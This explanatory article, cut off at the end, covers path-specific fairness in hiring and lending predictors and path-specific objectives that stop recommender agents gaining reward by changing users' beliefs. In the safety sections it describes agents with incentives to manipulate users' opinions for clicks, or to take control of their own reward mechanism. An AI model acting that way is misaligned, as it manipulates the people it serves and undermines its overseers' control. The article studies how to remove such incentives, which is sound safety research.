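# What path-specific fairness teaches about limiting AI influence on human beliefs

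## What does it mean to block a causal path?

A characteristic such as gender or race can affect an automated decision by several routes, and most people object to some of those routes but accept others. Path-specific fairness is an approach to discrimination that forbids only the influence along the objectionable routes. Path-specific objectives apply the same mathematics to AI safety. An AI system that learns by earning reward can sometimes earn more by changing what its users believe or want, and a path-specific objective doesn't count any reward gained that way. Both approaches rest on a theory of cause and effect associated mainly with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and both depend on blocking causal paths.

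Hiring is the usual example in fairness research. Employers increasingly use large language models to screen résumés. Gender is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that should not affect a decision in certain ways. It can affect a screener's score directly, through the applicant's name, or through education and experience, which may differ on average between men and women but which employers have reason to consider. *PopResume* (2026), a framework for auditing such screeners, separates a "business necessity" path through education and work experience from a "redlining" path through name and address. Comparing men's and women's average scores does not separate the effects of the two paths.

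In AI safety, the standard example is a recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a user sees next. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes one whose target is clicks. It can get them by showing people what they already like or by changing the people themselves, since a user in a more emotional state may click more predictably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews laboratory studies in which interacting with AI systems measurably changed people's beliefs, often at least as effectively as non-expert human persuaders did. It also lists training on user feedback as one factor that could make AI-generated content more persuasive. The laboratory studies do not establish how much beliefs change in ordinary use, but they give the concern some empirical support.

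### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A minimal graph for hiring has arrows from gender to experience, from experience to the score, and directly from gender to the score. One for the recommender has arrows from the item shown to the user's belief, from the belief to clicks, and directly from the item to clicks. Both graphs have a direct path from cause to outcome and a second path through an intermediate variable, called a mediator.

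A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which sets it from its direct causes and from independent noise, meaning everything about the case that the graph leaves out. With invented numbers, and with gender coded 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, the hiring model could be:

Experience = 4 + 2 × Gender + U

Score = Experience + 3 × Gender

Here U represents whatever makes one applicant's career longer or shorter than another's. Men in this population average two more years of experience than women, and the employer adds three points for being a man. A longer career raises the score, but the equations run in one direction only, so raising the score would not lengthen anyone's career.

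An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the recommender, do(Belief = neutral) removes the arrow from item to belief but keeps the arrows into clicks. Intervening is different from looking at the cases in which X happens to equal x. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical group of applicants, half of them men, in which 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a criminal conviction. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one, compared with 1% and 5% of women. The overall hiring rates show no penalty for a conviction, since they are 5.95% with one and 5.15% without. If convictions were assigned at random, as an intervention would do, the rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%. The first comparison hides the penalty because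 nearly everyone with a conviction is a man and the employer prefers men.

A counterfactual question is about a particular case, such as what this applicant's score would have been if she were a man. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) answers such questions with a three-step procedure from Pearl's work. Suppose a woman has five years of experience and a score of 5. In the first step, abduction, we infer the noise from the evidence, and 5 = 4 + 0 + U gives U = 1. In the second, action, we replace her gender with the constant 1. In the third, prediction, we run the remaining equations with her own U, which gives seven years of experience and a score of 10.

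### Changing a cause along one path only

The increase from 5 to 10 combines two effects that discrimination law separates. An American appeals court held in 1996 that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl (2013) expressed this test as a formula in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001.

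Experience(g) is the experience the applicant would have had with gender g, and Score(g, e) is the score she would get with gender g and experience e. The court's test compares her actual score with Score(man, Experience(woman)), which is a nested counterfactual, meaning a counterfactual with another one inside it. The applicant keeps the five years she accumulated as a woman, but the employer treats her as a man. Her score is then 8, which is 3 more than her actual score, and Pearl calls this difference the natural direct effect. If the employer instead treats her as a woman but she has the experience she would have had as a man, her score is Score(woman, Experience(man)) = 7, so the natural indirect effect is 2. The two effects add up to the total change of 5 because the equations are linear. They would not add up to the total if the employer gave men more credit than women for each year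 of experience.

Researchers can approximate the direct comparison in real experiments by sending out identical résumés under different names. Nested counterfactuals apply equally well to recommenders. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses one to describe the clicks a default post would get if the user's opinion were what it would have been after seeing a different post. This isolates the effect that the different post has on clicks only through the user's opinion.

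Holding a variable at the value it would have had without treatment can give a different result from fixing it at a chosen value, as a medical example from Pearl shows. A patient takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If we give him the drug but hold his aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If we instead fix the aspirin at a positive dose, the drug works.

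Now suppose that patients take the aspirin because the drug gives them headaches, and the manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would do without this side effect. Setting headaches to zero in the model wouldn't show this, because it would also remove headaches that people get for other reasons. The manufacturer needs a model in which only the path from drug to headache is inactive. When a path is blocked in this sense, the mediator still responds to everything except the change in the cause. If the path from recommendations to opinions is blocked in a model of a recommender, a user's opinion can still change because of the news, and the model leaves out only the change that the recommendation caused.

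### The path-specific effect

With several mediators there are more paths to choose among, and Pearl's general definition covers any selection of them. It needs a reference value x₀ for the cause, a new value x₁, and a set π of chosen paths. The new value travels along the paths in π, and every other path keeps the value it had under the reference. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, state it for the probability of an outcome y, here in slightly simplified notation:

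Effect along π = P(Y(x₁ along π, x₀ elsewhere) = y) − P(Y(x₀) = y)

To compute it, one goes through the equations one at a time and decides, for each input, whether it arrives along a chosen arrow. Suppose that gender affects an applicant's field of study, that gender and field both affect experience, and that field and experience both affect the score. Someone wants the effect along the single route from gender to field to experience to score, with "woman" as the reference and "man" as the new value:

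- The equation for field receives the new value, and yields the field she would have chosen as a man.
- The equation for experience receives that field, but it receives "woman" for gender, because the arrow from gender to experience is not on the route.
- The equation for the score receives the resulting experience, but it receives the field she would have chosen as a woman.

Field of study therefore has two values, one for each arrow leaving it. No applicant could have both at once, and setting the variables to fixed values would not reproduce this. The path-specific effect is a property of a modified model in which each arrow can be blocked separately.

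In a linear model the calculation reduces to arithmetic. One multiplies the coefficients along each chosen path and adds up the products. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, work through a case with a sensitive attribute A, two mediators M and L, and a decision Y, in which the direct effect of A and everything that passes through M count as unfair. In an application to census income data with a similar graph, A is sex, M is marital status and L is level of education. Writing (A→M) for the coefficient on that arrow, the unfair effect is

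(A→Y) + (A→M)(M→Y) + (A→M)(M→L)(L→Y).

The last product is easy to overlook because the effect of marital status on education and the use of education to predict income may both be unobjectionable. Those two arrows still carry forward any unfairness that entered at the arrow from sex to marital status. The sum excludes the separate effect of sex on education that does not pass through marital status.

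### Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness

Kusner and colleagues define a decision as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. With A for the attribute, X for the other observed features and Ŷ for the decision, the requirement is that

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person. Only the attribute changes, along with everything downstream of it. A decision that depends only on variables the attribute does not affect meets the requirement automatically. Kusner and colleagues insist on the individual comparison because an average can conceal a great deal: a system that strongly favoured half the members of a group and strongly penalised the other half could show no average effect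 at all.

The definition treats every path from the attribute to the decision as suspect. The standard counterexample is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the data that Chiappa and Gillam use, the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women among 4,526 applicants. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and the difference between the sexes disappears after an intervention on department. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own will consider the path from sex through department to admission fair, even though sex affects the outcome along it.

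Path-specific fairness accommodates this judgment. It requires only that the attribute have no effect along the set π of paths labelled unfair:

P(Ŷ(a′ along π, a elsewhere) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a)

When π contains every path, the formula reduces to counterfactual fairness, so Wu and colleagues' definition covers both counterfactual and path-specific fairness. It also allows a small effect along π, within a set tolerance. The mathematics can't determine which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a physical fitness test, which may be reasonable for applicants to construction jobs but not for accountants, even though the graph is the same for both jobs.

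The definitions give different results for the applicant with five years of experience. The table shows her score under three scoring rules, first as she is and then in two counterfactual versions.

| Scoring rule | As she is | Had she been a man, all paths | Had she been a man, direct path only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience + 3 × Gender | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Experience | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Experience − 2 × Gender | 5 | 5 | 3 |

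The first rule fails both tests. The second ignores gender, so it satisfies path-specific fairness if only the direct path counts as unfair. It fails counterfactual fairness, because gender still affects its output through experience. Deleting an attribute from the inputs therefore blocks only the direct path.

The third rule is counterfactually fair because it uses gender to subtract men's average head start. Kusner and colleagues describe the same effect in car insurance. If members of one race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, a linear price based on colour alone is unfair to them, but one based on both colour and race can cancel the bias. However, the third rule marks men down by two points on the direct path, so it would fail the court's test of everything else being the same. Path-specific fairness is usually a weaker requirement than counterfactual fairness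 because it covers fewer paths, but a rule that uses one path to offset another can be counterfactually fair without being path-specifically fair.

Authors also differ over what to hold constant. In their path-dependent version, Kusner and colleagues change the attribute but hold every feature outside the unfair paths at its observed value. Chiappa and Gillam choose a reference value of the attribute, such as "male", and use it along the unfair paths for everyone. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) warns against confusing the two.

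### A recommender with two items

The recommender problem needs no more machinery than this. Suppose that a system can show a user one of two items. Item H earns 3 clicks directly and leaves the user's beliefs alone. Item S earns 1 click directly and also shifts a belief by 2 units, and each unit of shift is worth another 3 clicks. The reference is to show nothing, which earns no clicks and shifts no belief. In equation form:

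Clicks = Direct clicks + 3 × Belief shift

| Item | Direct clicks | Belief shift | Clicks through the belief | Total effect | Effect with the belief path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

An ordinary agent maximises the total effect, so it picks S, which gets 7 clicks to H's 3. To block the belief path, we score each item with the belief held at its value under the reference, where nothing is shown. S then scores Clicks(S, Belief(nothing shown)) = 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, while H still scores 3, so the agent picks H. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training agents on scores of this kind.

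The arithmetic changes only the agent's score. If the system showed item S, the user's belief would still shift by 2 units and the user would still click 7 times. When Carey and colleagues discuss how to redesign a recommender, they acknowledge that a designer can do little about the influence of content on opinion but does choose the objective.

The choice of reference doesn't affect the ranking here, because the two sources of clicks add. If the reference had been to show S, the belief would be 2 for both items, and H would lead by the same margin, with 9 clicks to 7. The choice could matter if the belief mainly made S itself more attractive. A reference in which the user already held the shifted belief would then favour S, and one in which the user did not would favour H.

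### Where the person stands in the graph

Path-specific fairness limits how a person's attribute affects a decision, while the safety proposal limits what an agent gains by changing a person. In a hiring graph, the attribute is upstream of the decision, so the paths to block run from the person to the system. In a recommender graph, the person's belief is downstream of the system's decision, and the path to block runs from that decision through the belief to the system's reward.

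Everitt and colleagues define a concept for each arrangement. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if its decision depends on that variable under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate counterfactual fairness exactly when such an incentive exists. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its reward by influencing that variable, which requires a path from the decision through the variable to the reward. The natural indirect effect of item S through belief, 6 clicks, is an instrumental control incentive.

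The person's position also affects what a successful block achieves. For a rejected applicant, the harm is the effect along the unfair path, so if that effect is truly zero, she has no complaint about that path. For a recommender's user, the harm is the change in their belief, but the block only removes what the agent gains from changing it. The agent then has one less reason to change the belief, but as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, it may still do so systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else.

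## How has fairness research blocked paths, and how well did it work?

In 2017 and 2018, researchers tried three ways to build predictors that satisfy a definition of fairness: leaving out every variable that the protected attribute affects, fitting the predictor under a constraint, and correcting each person's data before using it. All three start from a causal graph that the researchers supply. They also tend to reduce accuracy, because an unfair path can carry information that helps predict the outcome, especially when past discrimination shaped that outcome.

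### Predicting from what the attribute does not affect

Kusner and colleagues build a counterfactually fair predictor by using only inputs that a protected attribute, such as race or sex, does not affect. But race and sex affect most of what an institution records about a person, so Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption. At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded variables that the attribute does not affect. At Level 2, the researcher assumes a hidden cause, such as ability, and estimates it from the recorded variables. At Level 3, the researcher gives each recorded variable an equation with an error term and uses the errors as inputs.

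Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting students' first-year average grades from race, sex, entrance exam score and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex affected all the scores, so Level 1 left them nothing to predict from. For Level 2 they assumed a graph in which a student's "knowledge", which is independent of race and sex, affects the exam score, the earlier grades and the first-year average. Race and sex also affect all three. A student's record then implies a range of likely values for knowledge, and the predictor uses only those. For Level 3 they predicted the exam score and earlier grades from race and sex alone, and kept the residuals (how far each student was above or below that prediction).

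The loss of accuracy was modest. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a prediction error, was 0.873 for a predictor that used all the data and 0.894 for one that omitted race and sex. It was 0.929 for the Level 2 predictor and 0.918 for the Level 3 one, about 6% and 5% higher than with all the data.

Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 graph was true, simulated students with a different race or sex, and plotted how the predictions of the two ordinary predictors shifted. They give no single before-and-after figure for the unfair effect. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions of both, even the one that omitted race. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak effect on grades and exam scores in the fitted model. The Level 2 and Level 3 predictors are fair by construction if the assumed equations are right.

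### Fitting a model under a constraint

Using only unaffected variables blocks every path, including those that people may consider fair. Nabi and Shpitser set out to block only some of them, in three steps:

- They choose the unfair paths and express the path-specific effect as a formula that they can compute from data.
- They fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, but they accept only values that keep the estimated unfair effect within a narrow band.
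- They adjust the way the model treats new people, whose data come from the real, unfair world and not from the fair world that the fitted model describes. For any variable whose equation the constraint involves, the model ignores the person's own value and averages over the values that the fair world would produce.

In one test, Nabi and Shpitser used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the county had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Their assumed graph let race affect reoffending directly or through prior convictions, with age and gender as background variables. For illustration, they treated the path through convictions as fair. The direct effect was an odds ratio of 1.3, meaning that a white defendant's odds of reoffending would have been 1.3 times as high if the defendant had been Black with the same convictions. Holding this ratio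 between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect, reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Deleting race from the model reduced it more, to 64.0%, which they attribute to race being informative.

The constraint reduced accuracy much more on the Adult data set, which consists of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated the direct effect of sex and all paths through marital status as unfair. Together these paths had an effect of 3.16, and holding it between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Much of this loss probably comes from the averaging step, because the constrained model predicts from sex and background variables such as age and nationality, without using the person's own education, occupation and working hours. Chiappa and Gillam describe an accuracy of about 74% on these data as that of a dummy classifier, which makes no real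 use of a person's features. By that standard, the constrained model had lost nearly all its value as a predictor. Deleting sex from the inputs did not reduce accuracy, but it left the effect through marital status in place.

### Correcting a person's data

Nabi and Shpitser thought a fair predictor must discard some information about a person. Chiappa and Gillam disagreed. A person's education may partly reflect unfair influences, but it also reflects much else, and averaging over education discards all of it. Their method instead subtracts only the unfair part at the time of the decision.

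Their linear example is easiest to follow with invented numbers. A is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the other group, M and L are two mediators, and each U is a person's own noise:

M = 2 × A + U_M

L = A + M + U_L

Predicted Y = 3 × A + M + L

Suppose that the arrows from A to Y and from A to M are unfair, while the arrow from A to L is fair. The unfair effect is 3 directly, 2 through M alone, and another 2 through M and then L, which makes 7. A person with A = 1, M = 5 and L = 8 has an ordinary prediction of 16. The correction works as follows:

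- Recover the person's noise from the equations, which gives U_M = 5 − 2 = 3 and U_L = 8 − 1 − 5 = 2.
- Recompute M without the unfair contribution from A, which gives 3.
- Recompute L from the corrected M, keeping the fair contribution from A, which gives 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.
- Predict Y from the corrected values without the direct contribution from A, which gives 3 + 6 = 9.

The result is the ordinary prediction minus the unfair effect, or 16 − 7 = 9. The calculation keeps each person's own noise, so two people of the same sex and age can still receive different predictions.

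The noise is free of the attribute's influence only if the equations are correct. If A affects M in some way that the model omits, the omitted part ends up in U_M, and the correction puts it back into the prediction. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replaced the linear equations with neural networks. They gave each corrected variable a hidden variable to represent the noise, and during training they penalized any difference between its distribution for men and its distribution for women.

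They tested this version on Adult, using nearly the same graph as Nabi and Shpitser, and on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants labeled as good or bad risks. For German Credit, they treated the direct effect of sex as unfair, along with its effect through the applicant's checking account, savings and housing.

| Study and data | Unfair paths | Unfair effect, before and after | Performance, before and after |
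|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues, law school | All | No single figure | Error 0.873, then 0.929 (Level 2) or 0.918 (Level 3) |
| Nabi and Shpitser, COMPAS | Direct | 1.3, then 0.95 to 1.05 | Accuracy 67.8%, then 66.4% |
| Nabi and Shpitser, Adult | Direct and through marital status | 3.16, then 0.95 to 1.05 | Accuracy 82%, then 72% |
| Chiappa and Gillam, Adult | Direct and through marital status | No figure | Accuracy 82.7%, then 79.4% |
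| Chiappa and Gillam, German Credit | Direct and through finances | No figure | Accuracy 76.0%, then 76.0% |

On Adult, correcting the data lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while the constraint had lowered it by 10. The comparison is imperfect because Chiappa and Gillam report how strongly the hidden variables still depended on sex, but not how much of the unfair effect remained. Their result also depended on when they stopped training. The table's figures are from 15,000 steps, and after 20,000 the fair predictor was no better than the dummy classifier. On German Credit, the unchanged accuracy could mean that the correction had little effect on accuracy or that there was little to correct.

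### Recent work on constraints and measurement

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, returned to the constrained approach and asked which predictor is the most accurate of all those whose average unfair effect is zero. For squared error, they derived a formula:

Fair prediction = ordinary prediction − Θ × D / σ²

Θ is the unfair effect in the ordinary predictor. D measures how much changing the prediction for people with particular features would change the average effect, and σ² is the average of D². The formula changes predictions most where D is largest, which tends to be among people whose combination of group and features is rare. Changing their predictions removes the average effect with the least loss of accuracy.

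One of their examples shows that the formula can bring the average gap between groups to zero but leave gaps between people with the same background. A background feature X ranges evenly from −2 to 2, and the share of people in the advantaged group rises with it, from 12% to 88%. The ordinary predictor gives the advantaged group 0.75 more at every value of X, and all of that difference counts as unfair. The formula reduces an advantaged person's prediction by 1.12 at X = −2, where such people are rare, but by only 0.15 at X = 2. After the correction, the advantaged group is still ahead by 0.22 at X = 0 and is behind by 0.52 at both ends of the range.

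Kusner and colleagues had warned that an average can hide opposite effects on different people, and the most accurate solution here produces such effects. Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge that the burden of the correction falls mainly on some groups, and suggest that constraints applied separately to people with similar features may sometimes be better.

Researchers can also use path-specific effects to measure how much an unfair path matters, without building a fair predictor. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) did this for pulse oximeters in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. They tend to read too high for patients with dark skin, so a dangerously low oxygen level can look acceptable. Zhang and colleagues studied how these errors affect invasive ventilation, in which a machine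 breathes for the patient through a tube.

Race can be related to ventilation in many ways, so they separated the path through oxygen measurements from the path through other measurements taken after admission, such as laboratory results and vital signs. They treated age, gender and earlier illness as background variables. They estimated the effect as the difference between two expected outcomes. In one, every variable takes the value it would have if the patient were Black. In the other, the oxygen measurements take the values they would have if the patient were white, and everything else stays as before.

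The effect on whether patients received ventilation was small. It lowered the rate for Black patients by 0.21 percentage points in a database of 37,222 admissions to hospitals across the United States, and by 0.46 points in a database of 4,897 admissions to one Boston hospital. The effect on duration was larger, lengthening ventilation for Black patients by 2.3 hours in the national data and 7.4 hours in the Boston data. It mattered that Zhang and colleagues separated the paths, because an analysis that ignored the other measurements tended to exaggerate the disparity in rates and could reverse its direction.

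However, the estimates do not isolate the oximeter's error. The oxygen path includes the oximeter's reading, the patient's true oxygen level from a blood sample, and the difference between the two. Zhang and colleagues included all three to capture the whole mechanism, and they acknowledge that not all of them are unfair in themselves. Some of the extra hours could therefore reflect real differences in patients' oxygen levels.

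### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Demographic parity is a much simpler requirement, under which decisions must have the same distribution in every group. Testing for it requires only comparing groups, without a causal graph. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness adds almost nothing to demographic parity.

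The first half of the argument assumes that a predictor is counterfactually fair and that the hidden personal factors it relies on have the same distribution in every group. Averaging over the members of each group then gives the same distribution of predictions, so demographic parity holds. The second half proves the converse. It starts with any predictor that satisfies parity and defines that predictor's output as the hidden personal factor. A new predictor then repeats that factor. In this model, changing someone's race does not change the factor, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

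Rosenblatt and Witter also compared the methods on the law school data. Their simplest benchmark takes an ordinary prediction, works out how far the student is above or below the average for their race and sex, and puts the student at the same relative position in the whole population. Its error was 0.919, compared with 0.936 for their version of Level 2 and 0.908 for their version of Level 3. Level 3 clearly failed a statistical test of parity, while Level 2 and the benchmark passed, so the benchmark had a lower error than the only causal method that passed. The benchmark also preserved the order of students within each group, which the causal methods changed a great deal.

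Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first half of the argument for a special case, in which every path counts as unfair and nothing confounds the attribute with the other variables. Silva, who co-wrote the paper that first defined counterfactual fairness, points out that an appendix to it had already discussed the connection. He rejects the converse with a counterexample. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in each group, and a predictor subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, much as Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark does. The predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds.

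Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's score and the score the same person would have had in the other group. If the correlation is 1, everyone would keep their relative position and the predictor is fair. If the correlation is 0.5, and both groups have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, someone who scores 2 would have scored 1 on average in the other group, and the prediction would have changed too. We cannot learn the correlation from actual scores, because we see each person in only one group.

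Silva has the stronger argument about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter state that they consider a setting in which they can build a causal model of their choice, but a model chosen to make a predictor come out fair doesn't show how a real applicant would have fared. The law school results also count against a full equivalence, because methods that satisfy the same definitions made very different predictions about individuals. Rosenblatt and Witter themselves found this surprising.

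Half of their argument still holds, and it gives an easy test. Under the stated conditions, a predictor that fails parity cannot be counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for an unconfounded model of Berkeley's admissions. Berkeley's decisions fail parity, so they also fail counterfactual fairness in that model.

The implication does not extend to path-specific fairness. The earlier rule that scores applicants on experience alone is path-specifically fair if the direct path is the only unfair one, but it fails parity because men score higher on average. Silva also notes that path-specific definitions have no trivial connection to parity. The dispute still matters for path-specific definitions because they too can depend on how the same person would have fared in the other group.

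### Checks against a known causal truth

In a simulation, researchers write the equations themselves, so they know the true effect and can check whether a method removed it. Nabi and Shpitser simulated 4,000 cases in which the true direct effect was about 3. They then fitted a model with the wrong form of equation for the outcome, constraining the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. The effect calculated from the fitted model was within that range. But when they measured it again with an estimator that works even if the outcome equation is wrong, it was 3.07, so the constraint had not removed the effect.

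Nabi and Benkeser tested their method on 1,000 simulated data sets at each of several sample sizes. With the right equations, it removed the unfair effect and came close to the best possible accuracy in large samples. They then left a necessary term out of the outcome equation and compared four ways of estimating the unfair effect. None reached the best possible accuracy. Two still removed the effect, one clearly did not, and with the fourth the effect seemed to drift away from zero as the samples grew. The other two estimators can correctly measure the effect in the true outcome even when the outcome equation is wrong, but the method needs to correct the effect in the flawed predictor, which can be different.

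Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on the Berkeley records, which they altered to favour men directly so that they knew which unfair path they had added. A predictor that used the added bias was 71.6% accurate, and one that used only department was 67.9% accurate. Their corrected predictor was 67.1% accurate, close to the department-only predictor, as expected if the method had removed the bias and kept the fair information. This evidence is indirect because they compared accuracies and did not measure how much of the unfair effect remained.

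Zhang and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data and on partly artificial data. For the latter, they trained models on real intensive-care records and treated those models as the true equations. In both cases the estimates approached the right answers as the samples grew. This supports the estimator, but the ventilation results still depend on the assumed graph. They would be wrong if the oxygen measurements and the other measurements shared a hidden cause.

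There is no known true effect to check the results on the original law school, COMPAS, Adult and German Credit data against, so each team's claim that it removed the unfair effect depends on its own causal graph. Kusner and colleagues defend this practice for their law school study by saying that they wanted to see how the method behaves when its assumptions hold, and that researchers normally test causal methods this way. They also acknowledge that even experiments on every variable would not generally settle which structural equations are right, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results.

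## How do path-specific objectives try to protect human beliefs?

The fairness methods change a predictor, while a path-specific objective changes the reward that an AI agent learns from. To design this reward, a developer first needs to know which variables the agent has a reason to influence. Developers can work this out with causal influence diagrams, which also show when the most accurate predictor has to be unfair.

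### Adding decisions and goals to a causal graph

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes, a utility node is a quantity it tries to maximise, and a chance node is any other variable. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. The other arrows represent causes. Every chance and utility node has an equation, but the decision has none until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that picks a choice for each possible observation. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected total utility.

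Everitt and colleagues developed the theory with two examples. In the first, a university predicts applicants' grades, and the utility is the prediction's accuracy. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grade. The predictor observes the applicant's school and gender, but gender has no effect on grades in this invented population.

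The second example is the recommender, whose decision is which posts to show and whose utility is clicks. The diagram adds the user's original opinions, which affect their opinions after seeing the posts.

### When the most accurate predictor is unfair

The graphical test for a response incentive, which means that every optimal policy depends on the variable, has two steps:

- Delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that cannot help. An observation cannot help if it carries no further information about the utility once the agent knows its other observations and its own decision.
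- Look for a directed path from the variable to the decision in what remains. If there is no such path, there is no response incentive.

In the grade example, gender carries no information about grades, so the first step deletes its arrow, leaving no path from gender to the prediction. The high school is informative, so its arrow stays, which preserves the path from race through high school to the prediction.

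By the fairness theorem mentioned earlier, some optimal policy is counterfactually fair exactly when the protected attribute has no response incentive. The theorem follows closely from the definitions, since a policy that does not respond to an attribute makes the same decision whatever the attribute is. It is useful because the test needs only the graph, not data. The university can use it to tell that the most accurate predictor need not treat men and women differently, but may have to treat applicants differently by race. Withholding the high school from the predictor removes the path from race, and therefore the incentive, but will probably make the predictions less accurate.

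The theorem applies only to optimal policies, so a badly trained predictor could still use gender even if that didn't improve its accuracy. The theorem also treats every path from the attribute as unfair. Carey (2024) extends the theory in an Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, and credits Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues with a corresponding criterion for path-specific effects.

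### When an agent gains by changing someone

The instrumental control incentive concerns influence in the other direction, from the decision to a variable. Write X(d) for the value that variable X would have had under some alternative decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some d makes these two quantities differ:

Expected utility with X set to X(d) ≠ Expected utility

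The agent keeps its actual decision, but X takes the value that the alternative decision would have produced. In the earlier two-item recommender, item S's clicks fall from 7 to 1 when the user's belief is set to what it would have been after item H.

The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the agent cannot affect X or affecting X cannot change the utility. If there is a path, some set of equations produces the incentive. For example, if every variable on the path copies the one before it, choosing 1 gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives a utility of 0. Resetting X to the value it would have if the agent chose 0 then removes the whole gain from choosing 1.

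In the recommender diagram, the user's later opinions pass this test. Their original opinions fail it because, although the system would get more clicks if it could choose them, no post can change what someone thought before seeing it. Carey points out that the test is conclusive only when it rules an incentive out. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not that it exists in a particular system or how strong it is.

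*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) had already presented the fairness and safety problems together. Its two examples were a job-application classifier that should not use a candidate's ethnicity and a learning agent that should not take control of its own reward mechanism. The table shows how the two problems correspond.

| | Fairness | Safety |
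|---|---|---|
| Sensitive variable | Protected attribute, such as race | The user's beliefs |
| Unwanted path | From the attribute to the decision | From the decision through the beliefs to the reward |
| Incentive | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
| What the designer changes | The predictor or its inputs | The reward used in training |
| Reference value | The attribute's value along unfair paths | The beliefs that would follow a default action |

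### Which parts of the world need protection

Farquhar and colleagues think that rewarding good changes in users' beliefs and penalizing bad ones is often the wrong approach, because someone would have to write down which beliefs are desirable. Leaving beliefs out of the reward does not help either, as the reward for clicks shows.

They call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. Subtle means that it is hard to specify a reward for it, which can happen for several reasons:

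- There may be no ethical ranking of its possible values, or it may be wrong to build one into a system. Political views are an example.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may be unable to describe it reliably.
- The agent may be able to disable the penalty. If the delicate state is the mechanism that computes the reward, an altered mechanism might no longer punish the alteration.
- The law may forbid the reward, as when deliberately moving the price of an asset counts as market manipulation.
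- The designers may want a division of roles, much as a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

A variable is manipulable if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Farquhar and colleagues treat influence as deliberate when the agent has an incentive to influence the variable, so the term applies to any agent, whatever goes on inside it.

Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes people safer only if the state is also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They give a similar example from computer security, where requiring a user to type out a full command before deleting a repository makes accidental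 deletion unlikely but does little to stop an attacker. The method suits states that are already protected against accidents but not against deliberate attack.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. This is a hypothesis about people, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics of the objective.

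### Scoring an action with the beliefs held back

The formal setting divides the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which the agent may use freely. At each step the agent acts, both parts change, and the agent receives a reward that can depend on either. For a recommender, Z could be users' preferences and S how often they visit.

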